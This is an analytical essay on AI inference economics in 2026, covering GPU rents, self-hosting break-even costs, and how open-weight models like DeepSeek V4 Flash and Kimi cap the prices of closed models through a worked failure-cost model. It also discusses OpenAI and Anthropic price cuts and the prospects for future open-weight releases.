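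The tracker lists every change as DeepSeek's, but the listed price probably switched between hosts, since input and output prices often moved in opposite directions on the same day. The swings continued into December, when the listed input price nearly tripled on December 3 and went back down the next day, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Such daily changes are weak evidence of cost, because no host's rent changes that fast.

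Hosts that sell flat subscriptions had less room to keep prices down. Synthetic, a small company that offers open-weight models for a monthly fee, raised its price from $20 to $30. *The real cost of cheap AI inference* quotes the company as saying that it had underestimated how much subscribers would use and that popular open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 had become bigger and harder to run. These models would have raised its cost per token even if GPU rents had stayed the same.

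### Running a model on one's own chips

A company can avoid hosts' margins by running the model itself, but then it pays for a whole server even if it doesn't have enough work to fill it. If it owns the server, it also gives up the rent it could charge someone else, which during a shortage may be much more than it spent on the chips.

Suppose a company wants to run Kimi K2.6 on eight B200s. At OpenRouter's listed price, it could instead buy the same tokens for $7.08 per million output tokens, including eight times as much input. The table gives the monthly cost of the server for three values of a GPU-hour, and the number of output tokens at which running the model costs the same as buying tokens:

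| Value of a GPU-hour | Server per month | Output tokens per month to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1.74, SemiAnalysis' implied cost for a very large cloud company | $10,200 | 1.4 billion |
| $6 | $35,000 | 4.9 billion |
| $9.95, the B200's peak rent in November 2026 | $58,100 | 8.2 billion |

If SemiAnalysis' benchmark counts both input and output tokens, the server can produce at most about 8.1 billion output tokens a month. To break even at $6 an hour, the company would have to keep it busy about 61 percent of the time, including nights and weekends, and at the November peak it could not break even. If the benchmark counts only output tokens, 7 percent would be enough at $6. To find out which is right, most companies would have to test their own requests on a rented server.

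Higher rents affect even companies that bought their chips before the shortage. A company that needs only a billion output tokens a month could buy them for about $7,100 and rent out its server for $35,000, at $6 an hour per chip. Using the server itself would leave it nearly $28,000 a month worse off, whatever it paid for the chips in 2025.

A company gives up no rent by running a model on a server it can't rent out, such as one in a hospital's own building next to patient records. Once the hospital has bought the chips, running them costs little more than electricity and staff. The hospital may also have to run the model itself if the law or its own rules forbid sending the records to a host.

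For most other customers, a developer's price increase is a weak reason to start self-hosting. A company that used V4 Flash through DeepSeek in August could switch to another host of the same model without buying hardware. By mid-November, the listed output price on OpenRouter was about a seventh of DeepSeek's August peak rate.

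## Whether open-weight models cap the price of closed ones

The cost of serving an open-weight model sets a floor under its price, because a host that charges less loses money. That cost may also cap what closed developers can charge, since customers can switch to those hosts if closed models are too expensive. People sometimes call this cap a floor too. When the blogger Alderson warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* of an oligopoly "without an open-weights floor", he means that nothing would stop a few closed developers from raising their prices.

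Alderson applies the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a dominant seller prices competitively if its customers could easily leave. He expects that a huge number of people would switch to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work, if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight. The threat of switching can restrain prices even while few customers switch. He compares open-weight models to generic medicines. Once a generic is on sale, the big drug companies cut their prices towards it and look for profit in newer treatments.

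For the cap to work, all of these have to be true:

- an open-weight model does the customer's task well enough;
- the customer can switch to it at a reasonable cost;
- hosts have enough chips to serve the customers who switch;
- developers keep releasing better open-weight models.

### What a more reliable model is worth

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per task and fails 5 percent of the time, while an open-weight model costs $3 and fails 30 percent of the time. Each failure costs the customer F dollars in lost time and repairs. The average cost of a task is then

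closed: 10 + 0.05 × F

open-weight: 3 + 0.30 × F

The closed developer can raise its price until the two costs are equal:

highest closed price = 3 + 0.30 × F − 0.05 × F = 3 + 0.25 × F

| Cost of a failure | Highest price the closed model can charge | Better choice if the closed model costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.00 | open-weight |
| $10 | $5.50 | open-weight |
| $28 | $10.00 | either |
| $40 | $13.00 | closed |
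| $100 | $28.00 | closed |

So the same open-weight model sets a different cap for each customer. The cap usually depends more on the open-weight model's reliability than on its price. If a failure costs $40, making the open-weight model free would lower the cap only from $13 to $10, but a new version that failed 10 percent of the time would lower it to $5.

If the customer can detect failures cheaply, failures matter much less. A programmer whose software tests every change automatically can try the open-weight model first and send only the failed tasks to the closed one. That costs $3 + 0.30 × $10 = $6 per task instead of $10. The closed developer keeps its price but loses 70 percent of the tasks.

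A closed developer doesn't have to keep every customer, either. Imagine three equally large groups of customers, with failure costs of $10, $40 and $100, and a closed model that costs $2 per task to run. If the developer can set only one price, these are its choices:

| Price just under | Groups that buy | Profit on one task from each group |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | all three | $10.50 |
| $13 | two | $22 |
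| $28 | one | $26 |

The closed model earns most at $28, where it handles a third of the tasks and collects 82 percent of the spending. The open-weight model has taken most of the work without forcing the closed model's price down. A second, equally reliable closed model would force that price down, because the two developers would undercut each other to win the customers whose failures cost the most.

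### Cheap models that most customers ignored

In 2025 open-weight models were much cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models, using this equation:

log(price) = a + b × (benchmark score) + c × (1 if open-weight, 0 if closed) + effects of other features

They estimated c at about −2, so an open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed one with the same score (e^(−2) ≈ 0.135). The discount ranged from 85 to 91 percent in other versions of the equation. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was only 25 percent in January 2025. It rose to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December, after closed models from xAI such as Grok Code Fast 1 became popular.

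If equal scores meant equal usefulness and switching took no money or effort, closed developers could not have kept three quarters of the tokens at those prices. Nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the leader scored above 0.7, so most customers did not need the best model. Either the scores missed something customers cared about, or customers had other reasons to stay with closed models.

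Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers of closed models could have saved by switching to open-weight ones. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens and 96 percent of revenue on OpenRouter. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models. For each week, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that some open-weight model beat on both price and benchmark score. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

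They then calculated that if everyone using a beaten model had switched, the average price would have fallen about 71 percent and the average score risen about 14 percent. Applying this to the whole market, which they estimate at $35.1 billion for 2025, gives savings of $24.8 billion.

This estimate is good evidence that the cap was loose in 2025, but weaker evidence that customers wasted $24.8 billion. OpenRouter handled only about half a percent of the market. The estimated savings also exclude switching costs and assume that a model with a higher benchmark score is at least as good at the customer's own work. At the average prices, a task of 10,000 tokens cost 1.9 cents on a closed model and 0.2 cents on an open-weight one. If a failure costs the customer $1, the closed model is worth the extra 1.6 cents as long as it fails at least 1.6 percentage points less often. A difference that small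 is hard to see in a benchmark score.

For a task of 10 million tokens, roughly what an agent's conversation used in October 2026, the closed model would cost $16.30 more at the 2025 prices. With a failure cost of $40, it would have to fail 41 percentage points less often to justify its higher price. Even if caching cut both prices by three quarters, it would have to fail 10 points less often. The growth of agents therefore gave customers a much stronger reason to care about token prices, and the cap should have tightened for the heaviest users.

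Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open-weight models would have paid if those models had not existed. Had they moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. The figure is small because few customers used open-weight models and because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were also cheap. But the estimate holds closed-model prices constant, so it leaves out any effect of open-weight competition on those prices. If closed developers had charged 10% more without that competition, their customers would have paid about $3.4 billion more, but nobody has measured how much more the developers would have charged.

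### Which customers can switch

Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms in Microsoft's Azure data. In mid-2025, about half of the firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for more than 90 percent of their use. They used a second model mainly to try it out.

In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle gives some of the reasons companies stay with closed models. Companies build systems around a closed model and keep refining them, so switching is expensive at first even if it saves money later. They may also have concerns about reliability, regulation or security that a closed developer can settle more easily. Other reasons are mistaken, such as the belief that using an open-weight model makes a company's data public even if the model runs on the company's own servers.

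A one-off switching cost raises the cap more for customers who run fewer tasks. Suppose a company needs $20,000 of testing and rewriting to change models and wants to recover the money within a year. This adds $20 to the cost of each task if the company runs 1,000 tasks a year, but only 20 cents if it runs 100,000. With a failure cost of $10, the closed model's provider can charge the small user up to $25.50 per task and the large one up to $5.70.

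This may explain two figures from 2026 that seem to conflict. Roytburg reported in September that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. Yet OpenRouter found that open-weight models handled 73 percent of its tokens in the week of November 9 and 78 percent two weeks later. Ramp's figure is a share of businesses, so a small firm that buys a few subscriptions counts as much as a firm running thousands of agents. OpenRouter's figure is a share of tokens, most of which come from agents whose developers can switch models by changing a setting.

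Closed models processed more tokens even as customers moved to open-weight models. Total weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Given their shares, open-weight models processed about 117 times as many tokens at the end as at the start, and closed models about 15 times as many. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of spending. The example with three groups of customers produces the same combination of a small share of tokens and a large share of spending when the closed developer gives up the cheapest work and keeps the work where failures cost most.

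The cost of a failure only roughly predicts what customers pay. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, although mistakes in legal work can be very expensive. Much of the legal use may have been routine reading of long documents that a lawyer would check anyway.

### What a chip shortage does to the cap

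Customers who leave a closed model still need chips elsewhere to run its replacement. Open-weight models handle 19 percent of tokens in large companies, according to an estimate Dubach cites. If those companies moved a quarter of their closed-model tokens to open-weight models, the traffic they send to open-weight hosts would more than double. On OpenRouter, where open-weight models already dominate, moving half of the closed-model tokens would increase open-weight traffic by only about 14 percent.

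The chips the closed developer no longer needed could in principle serve the customers who left, but the developer may hold them on long leases or use them to train its next model. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts tended to run more slowly when they had more tokens to process, which suggests that they have limited capacity even for ordinary changes in demand.

When chips are scarce, hosts pay higher rents and charge more, which raises the cap by the same amount. If the open-weight model in the example goes from $3 to $6 per task, the most the closed developer can charge a customer with a $40 failure cost goes from $13 to $16. A shortage therefore weakens the cap when closed developers are most tempted to raise prices.

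In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the peak-hour output price of V4 Flash to $1.32 per million tokens, just after OpenAI had cut the output price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $1.20. For part of the working day, DeepSeek therefore charged more for output from an open-weight model than OpenAI did for a closed one. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in early September that Luna cost less than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. The cap on closed-model prices remained, because other hosts could sell V4 Flash for less than DeepSeek did.

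### Why closed developers cut prices

Closed developers had rarely changed their prices before the summer of 2026. The launch prices in June, which Willison (2026) quotes from OpenAI, are the starting point for the cuts that followed. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the July cuts, and the update of August 10 to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* cancelled a planned price rise. These are the main list prices from June to November:

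| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra, after a 20 percent cut | $2 | $12 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after an 80 percent cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5, instead of a rise to $3 and $15 | $2 | $10 |
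| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1, same as Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Between June and September, the output price of Luna, the cheapest current OpenAI model, fell 92 percent, while the output price of OpenAI's best model rose from $30 to $50. The best model's output went from 5 times the price of Luna's to 100 times. Anthropic did not change the price of its top tier when it upgraded Fable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). We would expect this pattern if open-weight models were good substitutes for small closed models but poor substitutes for the largest ones.

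OpenAI gave a different reason, that its models had become cheaper to run. It said software improvements had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 percent, and experiments had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 percent. If those gains are separate, they lower the cost to about 0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 70 percent of its old level. Luna's price fell to 20 percent of its old level, so these gains explain only part of the cut. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI again credited better inference and caching for the September models.

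Lower costs make a price cut possible, but a seller without competitors could keep most of the savings, so some competitor probably pushed prices down, though it is unclear which. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both cheaper Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's battle with Anthropic. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) puts more weight on customers who were moving to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

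Part of the evidence for rivalry between the two American companies is timing. Anthropic dropped its planned price rise for Sonnet 5 eleven days after OpenAI's July cuts, though The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* notes that Anthropic did not explain the decision. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). The close timing of these releases is weak evidence about prices, since OpenAI must have prepared its launch well before.

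The price levels are more informative. OpenAI's September prices line up with a different competitor in each tier:

| OpenAI model | Price, input and output | Closest competing price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1, $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | Anthropic's Sonnet 5, $2 and $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, off-peak, $0.15 and $0.60 |

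Luna and V4.1 Flash both cost about $0.024 per million tokens for an agent that resends most of its text and has nine tenths of its input cached. This figure uses DeepSeek's off-peak rates and the cached rate for Luna implied by OpenAI's *Flagship models*. A closed developer was therefore selling at the price of an open-weight model, although the two models may differ in quality, which would make the comparison less exact.

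For the larger models, the two American companies seem to have watched each other's prices. Large open-weight models were generally not much cheaper. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that, for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token, the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90 percent less. Moonshot itself charged $3 for new input to Kimi K3, compared with $2 for Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

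Open-weight competition may still have mattered indirectly in the middle tier, since customers who moved from Sonnet or Sol to a smaller open-weight model would have hurt both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Ramp's data suggest that rivalry alone did not make the two companies' prices converge. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's customers paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's all year. Ara Kharazian of Ramp thought that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but was losing it as OpenAI gained token volume by charging less.

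OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead argues that the company's top model needs fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost of a finished task even at a high token price. In the example, this means a lower failure rate for the closed model, which raises the price customers will pay. With GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI cut the list price by 20 percent and the price of cached input by 60 percent.

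### Whether new open-weight models will keep coming

Nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded. Hosts can keep serving an old open-weight model as long as customers want it, and better chips and software will make it cheaper to run. Other companies can also train it further for particular tasks. A released model therefore permanently caps the price of what it can do.

Open-weight models don't cap the price of tasks they can't do. If a new closed model completes a task that every open-weight model fails, the customer's alternatives are a person, another closed model or leaving the task undone. Open-weight models can cap the price of that task only once one of them can do it, so the cap lags behind the best closed models. Nagle and Yue measured this lag on the GPQA science exam as the time until an open-weight model matched the best closed score. It averaged 27 weeks in the first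 half of 2024, 17 in the second half, and 13 in the first half of 2025.

The delay may have grown since. According to Tunguz, open-weight and closed models had similar scores for most of a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 pulled ahead in 2026. He expected open-weight developers to catch up again. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence.

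Releasing a model's weights makes it harder to recover the cost of training, because other hosts can sell the model without having paid to train it. In one week of September 2025, DeepSeek's models brought in about $76,000 on OpenRouter, part of which went to other hosts, while Anthropic's brought in $2.7 million. Competition between hosts makes the price cap effective, but it also leaves the developer with little money for its next model.

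Some developers have responded by restricting access to their models. Alderson reports that Meta, whose Llama models were once among the best known open-weight models, did not release the weights of its newer Muse Spark, though Tunguz counts Muse Spark among the open releases. Alibaba has released more of its models first, or only, through its own API. Mistral, a French developer, has put conditions on commercial use. DeepSeek, however, has made its licence more permissive.

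Some licence restrictions do not weaken the cap. Kimi K2.6's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, which costs a host almost nothing. A licence that barred other companies from selling access would matter far more, because the developer alone could then set the price, as it does for a closed model.

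The supply of open-weight models also depends on governments, since Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. The US rule of November 19 restricts these companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Closed developers could then charge a premium for new capabilities for much longer.

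Chinese developers may also lose some access to American models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, The Next Web reported. How much a ban would slow Chinese developers depends on how much they rely on distillation. One US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Alderson adds that distillation works only for a developer that already has a strong model to train.

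Some Western companies have also released large models. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

On those figures, if Ergo costs $1 per task, Opus can charge up to $1 + 0.20 × F, where F is the cost of a failure. At $10 per task, Opus is worth its price only when a failure costs more than $45. A programmer with automatic tests could try Ergo first and use Opus for the 35 percent of tasks that fail, at an average of $4.50 per task. If the tasks that Ergo fails are also hard for Opus, the programmer will save money but leave more work unfinished.
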